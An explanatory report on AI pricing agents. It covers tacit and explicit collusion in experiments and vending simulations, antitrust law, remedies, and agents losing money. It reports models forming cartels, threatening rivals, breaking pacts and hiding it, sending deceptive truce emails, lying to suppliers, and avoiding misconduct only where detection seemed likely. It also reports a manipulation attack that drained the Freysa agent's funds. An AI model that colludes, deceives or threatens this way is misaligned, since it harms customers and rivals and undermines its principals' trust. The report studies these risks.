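Four sellers can also keep prices high, depending on the model. In Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the average price in markets with four Claude Haiku 4.5 agents was $1.91, over 40% above the competitive price. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four identical agents charged the highest allowed price from round 74 onward. None of these experiments had more than five sellers, while a popular monitor may have dozens.

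But the number of sellers on the market may matter less than the number a buyer considers. The shopping agents in *Magentic Marketplace* contacted only a few businesses and usually took the first proposal they received. When buyers shop like this, a seller gains fewer customers by cutting its price. If undercutting brings the shop $12 instead of $16, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.33. Careless shopping agents could therefore help sellers keep prices high, even if the sellers never exploit any of them individually.

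### Mixed models and who profits

Real competitors may buy their agents from different companies. The evidence is mixed on whether this lowers prices. It seems likely to, because an agent should find it harder to predict a rival that thinks differently.

A difference in model size alone didn't help buyers. When Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the price ended 21% above the competitive level, nearly the same as with two large models. Both agents were patient and saw the same data, so neither had more reason to undercut than before, but they took more than twice as long to settle. In one run, the large model kept its price fairly steady, averaging $1.82 over the first 344 rounds, while the small model's price varied more and eventually followed. The large model's price then fell to about $1.75, just below the small one's $1.80.

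Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented prices from settling. The language model tried to hold a steady price, but the program kept jumping between prices. Few shops are likely to choose such a program, though, because it takes so long to train.

Lee tested four families of language models, using the cheapest version of each with reasoning set to the minimum. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, and each combination of models ran 20 times. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05. The table shows the sellers' profits on a scale from 0% (competitive profits) to 100% (monopoly profits).

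| The four sellers | Extra profit captured | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| All Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT | −15% | $2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 | 16 of 20 |
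| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Mixing the models didn't lower profits in general, and Gemini's presence mattered more. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, and then these two models nearly stopped changing them. Markets that started at higher prices tended to settle at higher prices. Only the market with one agent of each model was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market. The other effects of mixing were too uncertain to rely on individually, and new versions of the models may behave differently.

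The figure for GPT-5 nano, the GPT model in the test, is negative because its sellers priced too high, not because they competed hard. In most of these markets, prices drifted far above the monopoly price, and sellers lost so many customers that profits fell below the competitive level. Buyers were worse off than they would have been with a cartel.

The seller that kept the price up gained less than the one that undercut it. When two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents shared a market, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. The DeepSeek sellers captured 87% of the extra profit per firm and the Gemini sellers 59%. Across the pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Economists have long described the same pattern in human markets, where one firm leads with a high price and the others charge slightly less and take its customers.

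The two Gemini sellers earn less than their followers, but they would do worse if they both switched to DeepSeek. The market would then have no leader, and they would capture 24% instead of 59%. Lee didn't test what would happen if only one of them switched.

When Fish and colleagues gave two competing sellers different versions of the prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less than the other and earned more. A firm that tests prompts for profit might therefore switch to that version. If its rival does the same, both end up with the prompt that produces lower prices.

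### Collusion or a failure to learn

Some researchers doubt that high prices of this kind are collusion. A program might charge too much because its model of its customers is wrong.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore their rivals' prices. In one of their examples, a seller's demand is, on average:

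sales = 2.5 − (own price) + 0.4 × (rival's price)

With no production costs, the competitive price is about $1.56, and the price that maximizes the two sellers' joint revenue is about $2.08. Suppose the two prices happen to rise and fall together. When a seller raises its price by $1, its sales drop by only 0.6, because the rival's increase sends some customers back. A seller that ignores its rival concludes that its sales are 2.5 − 0.6 × (own price), and the best price for that demand is $2.08. Both sellers end up at the collusive price, even though neither threatens the other or takes the other's price into account.

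When Wu and Zeevi simulated sellers that experimented less and less over time, one run ended near the competitive price, another near the collusive price and a third in between. Prices became competitive if the sellers kept experimenting enough. They also became competitive when sellers took rivals' prices into account, and those sellers earned more than sellers that didn't. If high prices come from experimenting too little or ignoring rivals' prices, firms have reason to buy better software, and prices should then fall.

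This result differs from the experiments in which seeing rivals' prices helped language models charge more, because the sellers use the information differently. Wu and Zeevi's sellers use it to work out what customers want, and then choose the most profitable price for the next round. The language models also take into account how a rival might react later, which can lead them to compete less.

Researchers can test the two explanations by cutting one seller's price and watching the other. The other seller should retaliate if punishment keeps the price high, but the undercutter may keep the extra profit if the high price is a mistake. Calvano's Q-learning programs retaliated, which suggests more than a mistake, although other researchers argue that similar results can occur when programs experiment too little.

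The language models are harder to classify. In Lee's markets, once prices had settled, Gemini agents lowered their price after a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. Even a one-in-five chance of retaliation could deter a patient seller if the retaliation lasted forever, but a seller that stayed a few cents below Gemini usually kept its advantage. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at the opening price of $3.00, where each seller made less than half the competitive profit, and the agents described this in their notes as stable cooperation. GPT-5-mini made a similar error when Keppo and colleagues reran their experiment with it. Two patient agents charged $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price but only about 7% more profitable, so a cartel trying to maximize profit would not choose it. The model was also very sensitive to its instructions, and two patient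 agents asked to avoid collusion charged almost as little as cost.

At least some of the high prices come from agents that open too high and stop adjusting too soon, while others fit the textbook account better. Whether to call all of this collusion depends partly on the definition. Fish and colleagues use the word whenever learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone having designed them to. Bichler and colleagues avoid it because it has a specific meaning in competition law. A buyer who pays $1.80 loses the same amount whatever the cause, but the cause matters for predicting what happens next. Competitors can undercut a seller that overprices by mistake, whereas a credible threat of retaliation deters them from doing so.

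### Petrol stations and online shops

The best field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany and predates language-model pricing. As Lee summarizes it, a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had merely helped a station understand its customers, a lone adopter should have gained as well. The result fits tacit collusion better, but it also fits the idea that two programs can mislead each other. Margins alone can't distinguish between these two explanations, because they don't show how one program would have reacted to a price cut by the other.

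Research on Amazon has found patterns of automatic price changes that are consistent with tacit collusion. Another study found that when one seller can change its prices faster than others, prices rise for all of them. A slow seller knows that the fast one will immediately undercut any price it sets, so it gains little by lowering its price. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. Weaker competition could explain this, but a firm can also raise its markup by cutting costs or by learning which customers will pay more.

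AI can push prices down as well. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, a language-model agent that updated its prices every 25 rounds took more than 70% of the profit from older learning programs, mostly by undercutting them. Buyers kept 72% to 84% of the surplus. If a shop's competitors still use slow or simple software, its first language-model agent may start by charging less.

Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and so has Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such systems were too new to have produced large-scale public data. Once the data are available, the German study suggests checking whether margins rise only after the second competitor has switched to AI pricing.

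## Price-fixing agreements that agents make by message

So far, the two dealers' agents have both kept their prices at $95 without communicating. Agents that can message each other can instead make a deal. *Explicit collusion* is an agreement between competitors, made by communicating, to fix prices or divide a market. Colluding by message can get sellers to a high price faster than tacit collusion, and it leaves a written record.

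### What a message adds

Sellers that can't communicate have to find a common price by trial and error, which took two patient agents about 195 rounds in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues. With messages, they need only one exchange if one agent writes "$95 from Monday?" and the other agrees. Agents can also use messages to explain price cuts. If one dealer has to sell a scratched monitor for $70, telling the other why may prevent a price war.

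Competitors can also agree on who sells what. If the operators of two adjacent vending machines agree that one will stop selling drinks and the other will stop selling snacks, each can set prices without competing with the other. Cheating is easy to spot because anyone can see a can of cola in the snack machine. Miranda (2026) reports in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* that Claude Opus 5 proposed such a split in a simulated vending business, reasoning that it would not be an anticompetitive agreement.

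In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that an agreement between competitors to divide a market is unlawful in itself. Two companies had competed to sell exam courses to law graduates in Georgia until one agreed to leave the state to the other. The price of the remaining course rose from $150 to more than $400.

Agents can use threats and rewards to keep rivals in a price-fixing agreement. A price cut punishes a rival, but without a message the rival may not understand the reason for it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes an email in which Claude Opus 4.8 told a competitor that it and a partner had "far deeper reserves" for a price war, and asked the competitor to restore its prices. Opus 5 tended to offer discounts instead. It offered to sell stock to rivals cheaply in bulk if they kept their retail prices up, so a rival that undercut it would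 lose the discount.

Messages seem to help sellers collude in auctions too. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), language models acted as sellers in a market where buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when the two meet. The sellers colluded more when they could write to each other directly. Their tendency to collude also depended on the model and on whether someone was overseeing them or pressing them to hurry.

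A seller in such an auction can abandon a cartel at any moment. Suppose five dealers with a $60 limit agree to ask $95, and a buyer bids $85. Whichever dealer takes the bid first gains $25, and the other four lose a customer. For the cartel to hold, the dealers therefore also have to agree to turn down profitable bids below $95.

### Why partners cheat, and who loses

Suppose two agents run neighboring vending machines. Each agent pays $1 per can, and 100 people a day buy one from whichever machine is cheaper. If the agents compete, the price settles at $1.20 and each earns $10 a day. If they agree to charge $2, each earns $50. But if one agent then charges $1.99, it gets every customer and earns $99, while the other earns nothing.

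The cheated agent is then both a conspirator and a victim. Compared with competition, its principal gains $40 on each day the agreement holds and loses $10 on each day the partner secretly undercuts. According to Miranda, Opus 5 once promised a rival, Moonshot's Kimi K3, that their pact would last all year, then broke it without notice 12 days later and waited a week to admit it. At those rates, 12 days of cooperation followed by seven of undercutting would still leave the cheated side $410 better off than under competition.

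A truce that is false from the start does more damage. In another game, Opus 5 emailed a proposal to end the price war, while its records showed that it planned to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products. A rival that believed the email and raised its price to $2 would lose $10 a day, with no good days to offset the loss. If the competitive price is the benchmark, Opus 5 would have exploited that rival, even though the rival was trying to overcharge its own customers.

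Cheating may not help the customers much. At $1.99 they still pay 79 cents more than they would if the machines competed. During the 12 days when both sides kept the agreement, customers would overpay by $960. Under US law, customers who sue a cartel can recover three times the overcharge, and each member is liable for the full amount and can't make the others contribute. The cheated side could therefore owe $2,880 for a scheme that earned it $410. It also couldn't get a court to enforce the agreement against the cheat.

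### The vending-machine cartels of 2026

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' vending simulation, agents can email each other under pseudonyms, trade stock and complain to management. Customers almost always choose the cheapest machine, so undercutting pays well. TechRepublic reports that management never acted on complaints and answered each one with the same automatic reply, which said the report "may or may not be acted upon".

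| Games | Models | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Five, reported in June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| Six, reported in July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six |
| Four, reported in September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

In earlier tests, which Andon Labs reported in May, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and accepted a price-fixing agreement. It then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Soon afterwards it noted that "the collusion held perfectly".

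Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered offering a rival a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Fable 5 started the cartels but finished behind both rivals. GPT-5.5 refused every invitation in these five games, although it had taken part in cartels in an earlier test.

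Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more simulations of other businesses. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, so it had more chances to make a deal. Email volume doesn't explain the whole difference, because coordination also came up more than twice as often per email in Fable 5's messages.

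In July, Opus 5 first rejected a cartel, citing the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, which prohibits price-fixing, but it later proposed one. *Заработал больше всех — и тут же начал угрожать конкурентам* (Antipov, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused and said that Opus 5 should be removed from the test for illegal conduct, and that Opus 5 responded with threats and offers of payment. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol itself suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

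Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts don't show which model was the least reliable partner, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Sol won despite breaking far fewer agreements than Opus 5. Several news reports mistakenly credit Opus 5 with the highest balance in these games, citing its average from running a machine alone.

### What training seems to change

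By September, the newest Claude model, Opus 5.5, behaved very differently. Andon Labs counted roughly thirty times when it refused to fix prices and none when it agreed. Training may have made it refuse cartels, but it still lied to suppliers.

Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 in the solo runs, where it had no rivals to collude with, so its restraint toward rivals can't explain the difference.

An earlier change to Claude's training gives some support to the idea of a trade-off. According to Antipov, Anthropic removed some training on running a business and guarding against dishonest partners before it released Opus 4.8. Andon Labs thinks the same skills had made earlier models both more profitable and more dishonest. Opus 4.8 colluded less than its predecessors, but it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and paid suppliers about twice as much.

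The two seem separable, though. The top earner in the solo test, GPT-6 Astra, was honest with suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games without a cartel.

The reason a model refuses to collude may matter as much as how often it refuses. When Opus 4.8 refused, it usually cited the risk of being caught, in one case writing that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. A model that refuses because it might be punished may collude once it concludes that nobody is watching. Andon Labs also found that Fable 5 would lie and collude but wouldn't commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. The lab speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what is harmful.

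These results come from a few games in which the models often suspected that the games were not real, and Opus 5.5 faced different rivals from Opus 5. Still, cartels appeared in all six games with Opus 5 and in none of the four with Opus 5.5, a large change between two versions of one product. A firm that tested its pricing agent in July would have learned little about the version it was running in September.

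### Agreements and parallel prices in law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Competitors who agree on a price violate the law even if the price is reasonable, and even if they never carry out the plan. If people at real firms had made the 11 agreements that Opus 5 broke, breaking them would not have been a legal defence.

Charging the same high price as a rival isn't illegal by itself. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that businesses don't break the law merely by acting alike. A court needs further evidence of an agreement, such as messages between the firms, or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. The dealers who hold out for $95 because each fears a price war have probably done nothing illegal.

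NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 answered a cartel invitation with "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices". In private, it reasoned that matching its rivals' higher prices would probably earn everyone the most. A US court might well find no agreement there, since the agent refused in writing and then chose its own price, even though its customers would still pay the price the cartel wanted.

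A proposal to fix prices can be illegal even if nobody accepts it and no agreement exists. In 1982, Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, telephoned the head of a rival airline, Braniff, and told him: "Raise your goddamn fares twenty percent. I'll raise mine the next morning." The head of Braniff recorded the call and gave the recording to the government. A federal appeals court let the government sue for attempted monopolization, because the two airlines together would have controlled much of the market. Sol's complaints about Opus 5 could have served as similar evidence, but nobody was paying attention to them.

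European law is somewhat broader because it also forbids "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without a full agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could presume that agencies which knew of the message and didn't object had taken part in a concerted practice, but that sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency had read it. If an AI agent reads such a message and nobody at the firm does, it isn't clear whether the firm knew of it.

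### Who answers for an agent's agreement

In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors. He had written software to keep prices at the levels the sellers wanted. The case was easy because people had made the agreement and the software only carried it out, whereas a language model can make the agreement itself.

Courts have long held companies responsible for what their employees do at work. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from suppliers that didn't contribute to a local business association. A federal appeals court upheld the company's conviction even though his managers had told him not to do this. If courts apply the same rule to software, telling a pricing agent not to collude won't protect the firm if the agent colludes anyway.

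Software isn't an employee, and a firm could argue that two programs can't have the common understanding that an agreement requires. The majority in Singapore's *Quoine* case gives this argument some support, because the judges looked at what the person behind each program knew, and a programmer who asked only for profit hasn't agreed to fix prices.

But that argument would also undermine purchases the agent makes by email, and a firm that lets its agent send emails and set prices will usually expect other firms to honour those. It would be odd if the same authority covered an order for 1,000 cans but not an agreement on what to charge for them. Criminal cases are harder because prosecutors have to prove intent, and if nobody at the firm read the agent's emails, there may be no person who intended to fix prices.

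The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar problem with outside contractors in *VM Remonts* (2016). It held that a company is liable for a contractor's collusion if the company directed the contractor, knew of the plan, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. After the Arena results, a firm that gives an agent a profit target and its competitors' email addresses would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a cartel.

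### Competitors that share software

Competitors can also coordinate through a supplier without writing to each other. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and vacancies, which the software used to recommend rents to competing landlords.

RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025 that included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. Its software may not use competitors' private data when it sets a rent, and RealPage may train its models on that data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also change features that kept rents from falling and accept a monitor. In a separate case brought by renters, more than two dozen property companies agreed in October 2025 to pay over $141 million in total.

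Using the same pricing software as competitors is not enough for an antitrust claim. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing program. A federal appeals court rejected their claim that the hotels' licences for the program restrained trade. The court didn't consider whether the hotels conspired with each other, because the guests had dropped that claim. The guests also didn't allege that the program pooled the hotels' confidential data.

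New York and California have gone further than the federal statute. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that uses data from several landlords to coordinate rents. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

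These laws mostly concern software that several competitors use. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were separate models that emailed each other, so the older rules on conspiracy fit their case better. The two problems could occur together if many dealers rented their sales agents from one company. It could coordinate prices by passing each dealer's plans to the other dealers' agents, even if the dealers never emailed each other.

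### Measures against collusion

The easiest measure is to tell agents not to collude, but the evidence that this works is mixed. It worked on the GPT-5-mini agents that Keppo and colleagues tested, but *Institutional AI* (2026) found no reliable improvement from a written ban. The sellers in its experiment chose how much to produce, in a market where producing less raises the price. The experiment compared three sets of conditions over 90 runs each, using six combinations of models.

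Without any rules, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. In the version that worked, the agents were subject to a public list of rules and penalties. A separate program looked for evidence of coordination, applied the penalties and kept a log that nobody could alter. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs (five in 90), and the average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8. Unlike any competition authority, the program could watch the whole market and act immediately.

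*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three measures against collusion on agents that couldn't send messages. The experiment used the same market and two prompts as Fish and colleagues, but replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and ran each prompt 21 times. Before any measure was applied, 76% of runs with the prompt that warned against undermining profits ended above the competitive price, and about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, 29% ended above the competitive price and none above the monopoly price. The measures therefore had less overpricing to correct than they would have had with GPT-4.

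A warning added to the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. The second measure deducted expected damages, which depended on the overcharge, from the sellers' profits. It brought prices under the first prompt close to the competitive level, and prices under the two prompts no longer differed significantly.

The design follows a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price that a cartel eventually settles on, while damages lower it. A $1,000 fine costs the vending cartel the same whether it charges $1.50 or $2, so the fine gives it no reason to choose the lower price. Triple damages grow with the overcharge. If the cartel has a one-in-ten chance of paying them, they cost it an average of 30 cents for every dollar it overcharges, and once the chance reaches one in three, they cancel the whole gain.

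Few cartels face odds that bad, and damages can't deter an agent that doesn't know about them. A firm could subtract expected damages from the profit figures its agent sees, but it has little reason to do so unless it expects to be caught.

Garra's third measure, an extra seller that competed for the same customers, had the strongest effect. With either prompt, prices fell below the competitive level for a market with that extra seller. This suggests that the agents overreacted to it, since a seller could usually earn more at such prices by raising its own. Buyers would gain while prices stayed that low, but somebody would have to pay for the extra seller. It would also have to stay out of the cartel, and the other sellers could email it an invitation to join.

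In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found across nine models that reading agents' reasoning was not enough on its own to test for collusion.

Firms can also limit what their agents can do. A pricing agent that can't email competitors can't propose a cartel to them, whatever its prompt or training. But a complete block would also stop honest trade, because competitors sell stock to each other, as the Arena agents did. A firm could instead give wholesale trade to a separate agent that has no say over retail prices, and have a person read its messages. Someone should read them because an agent can put a demand about retail prices inside an ordinary wholesale offer, as Opus 5 did with its discounts.

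### Whether the law needs new rules

The main argument for new rules is that the legal distinction between agreements and parallel pricing no longer protects buyers. Ignoring parallel pricing does little harm if competitors seldom keep prices high for long without communicating, but language models have done this repeatedly in experiments. A buyer loses as much when Fable 5 matches a competitor's high prices without communicating as when a cartel sets them. A rule that punishes only messages could also encourage firms to use agents that collude without sending any.

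In 1962, the legal scholar Donald Turner argued against outlawing parallel prices. He said a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals when it sets a price, because no sane manager could obey. Harrington replies that although a court can't inspect a manager's reasons for matching a price, it can order tests of a pricing program and forbid programs that punish rivals for price cuts. Fish and colleagues rewound their market and changed an agent's notes, which showed that such tests are possible.

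Opponents can answer that most of what happened in the Arena is already illegal when firms do it, so authorities need evidence rather than a new law. A ban on prices above the competitive level would also require someone to know that level. Researchers can calculate it in a simulation because they wrote the demand formula, but nobody has that formula for real vending machines. Such a ban would also apply to sellers that overcharge by mistake and lose money, like Lee's GPT agents. A ban on using rivals' public prices would be easier to enforce, but a new shop would find it hard to undercut its competitors without looking at their prices.

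Requiring firms to keep the messages their agents send to competitors, and to show them to an authority on request, avoids most of these objections. It would cost an honest firm almost nothing, and it would have exposed every cartel in the Arena. It would not stop sellers from matching each other's prices without exchanging messages. The case for a new prohibition on that behavior still rests mostly on simulations and on studies of older pricing software, such as the one on German petrol stations.

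## Capital allocation and losses that spread between agents

A reseller gives an agent $1,000 to buy untested pallets of returned monitors and sell whatever works. Each pallet has a 60% chance of doubling the money the agent puts into it and a 40% chance of being worthless. Every purchase is a good bet, since $100 turns into $120 on average. But the agent also has to decide how much of its capital to risk each time, and if it risks too much, it can still lose nearly everything.

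### Why good bets can ruin an agent

Suppose the agent stakes half of its capital each time. A win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, so one of each leaves 75% of what it had. It would have to win about 63% of its bets to break even, and it wins only 60%. If it stakes a share f, its capital changes in the long run by this factor each round:

growth = (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

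| Share of capital staked | Long-run change per round | $1,000 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.5% | $4,500 |
| 20% | +2.0% | $7,490 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $783 |
| 50% | −3.3% | $33 |

The stake that maximizes growth here is 20%. At even odds, it equals the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 0.6 − 0.4. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published the general rule in 1956.

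An agent that looks only at averages won't see the danger. Staking half raises the average capital by 10% a round, to about $13.8 million after 100 rounds. That average comes almost entirely from a few very lucky runs. A run with 80 wins, for example, would end with over $100 billion. About three agents in four would finish with less than they started with. Telling an agent to maximize its average profit makes things worse, because the average is highest when the agent stakes everything each round, which gives it a 0.6% chance of surviving ten rounds.

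An overconfident agent can lose money just as a reckless one does. If it believes that it wins 70% of the time, it stakes 40% of its capital under Kelly's rule, and that capital slowly shrinks. Staking too little does much less harm, since an agent that stakes 10%, half the best amount, still gets three quarters of the best growth rate. The agent could have calculated this before it bought a pallet, so a principal who would have refused such large stakes has suffered an unintended loss.

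In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), each model ran a simulated online shop five times, and the average results did not show how much the models differed in risk. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 finished with almost the same average assets, ¥258,000 and ¥259,000, but Opus 4.6 went bankrupt in two runs and Opus 4.7 in none. GPT-5.5 also went bankrupt twice, yet its average of ¥702,000 was higher than that of most models that never did. Someone who owns a single shop can't average over five runs, so they might sensibly prefer a model with a lower average but less risk of bankruptcy. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had higher averages than GPT-5.5 and no bankruptcies. However, five runs is a small sample, and bankruptcies can have causes other than oversized bets.

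### Models trading with real money

The research lab Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade real money without human help. The contest is meant to show how models behave with real money at stake, not to sell a trading tool, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 asked whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance.

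In the first season, six models started with $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks, until 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
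| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at 63%. It also reports that all six had the same prompts but traded differently. Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the others, and Claude rarely did.

A single two-week run can't separate skill from luck. The models also traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader hold positions several times larger than their capital. If a position is five times the trader's capital, a 10% move against it wipes out half of that capital. The gap between first and last place may therefore reflect the size of the models' bets as much as the quality of their forecasts.

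*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more recent test in which agents ran whole businesses with real money. Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. Each business had a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The agents couldn't contact strangers to find customers, and they had to deliver every product within 24 hours. They started on 30 November 2026, and 77 hours later all 15 businesses had lost money.

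GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that left the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten it, so the ranking mostly reflected caution. Few human businesses make a profit in their first three days either, so the result is weak evidence that these models can't run a business, but it does show they could spend money faster than they earned it.

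### Agents that gave their money away

In February 2026, Nick Pash, who worked at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde its own cryptocurrency wallet. Two days later, a user on X asked it for money to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent tried to send him four dollars but sent its entire holding of a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke. According to ForkLog (2026), the agent wrote that it had never laughed so hard and put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars.

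The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) gives a higher value and a likely cause. A crash had wiped the agent's knowledge of its balance but left the wallet intact, so the agent mistook everything it owned for a recent purchase. Both valuations probably overstate what the coins would have fetched, because selling so many at once would have lowered the price.

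Other agents have lost money to people who set out to take it. In November 2024, the makers of an agent called Freysa told it never to release its prize fund and charged people for each attempt to make it do so. On the 482nd attempt, someone got it to treat its function for sending money as one for receiving money, and won about $47,000. In March 2025, an attacker broke into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrencies, and had it send out about $106,000 in a transfer that, like Freysa's, was final.

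The harm can also continue after the owner notices it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) describes an agent that sets up a pyramid scheme with a smart contract. Authorities might be unable to dismantle the contract, or to shut down the agent if it runs on a decentralized network. There may then be no funds to confiscate and nobody to prosecute.

### The $23 million book about flies

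A loss can spread when one agent uses another agent's decision as data. In April 2011, Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, found two Amazon sellers asking $1.7 million and $2.2 million for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on how flies develop. Used copies cost about $35.

Eisen watched the prices for several days and worked out how each seller set them. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's. The second seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27% (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268).

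If the second seller starts at $100, for example, the first asks $99.83. The second then raises its price to $126.84, the first follows with $126.63, and the second goes to $160.89. At this rate, a $50 book would cost about $23.9 million after 55 rounds. The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The first seller then cut its price to $106.23, and the second dropped to $134.97.

Each rule makes some sense by itself. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't have the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a price high enough to cover that purchase. It could still hope to win orders because it had better reviews. But when each seller sets its price as a multiple of the other's, prices rise without end if the two multipliers give more than 1 when multiplied together,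 and fall if they give less than 1. With the first seller's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup above 0.17% by the second would eventually have raised the book's price to a million dollars.

Nobody seems to have bought a copy at these prices, so the sellers lost only the sales they could have made at a normal price. A buyer's agent with no price limit could have lost far more, as the borrowers did in the *Quoine* case. A language model would probably detect that $2 million is the wrong price for a textbook, but it might not detect a problem if two programs gradually doubled the price of an obscure machine part.

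### Sellers that undercut each other into bankruptcy

When every seller undercuts its rivals, the same kind of feedback pushes prices down. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested this in a simulated market called The Crash. Over a simulated year, five firms sold the same product to about 30 customers a day. Each firm started with $500 and paid $1 for every unit it ordered, plus $2 a day in overheads. Each customer compared prices at a few randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of cash closed permanently.

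If the firms share the customers equally, each sells six units a day and must charge at least $1.33 to cover its overheads. A firm that charges $0.95 and takes all 30 customers loses $3.50 a day. The table shows the results when customers compared three firms and all five firms ran on the same model.

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
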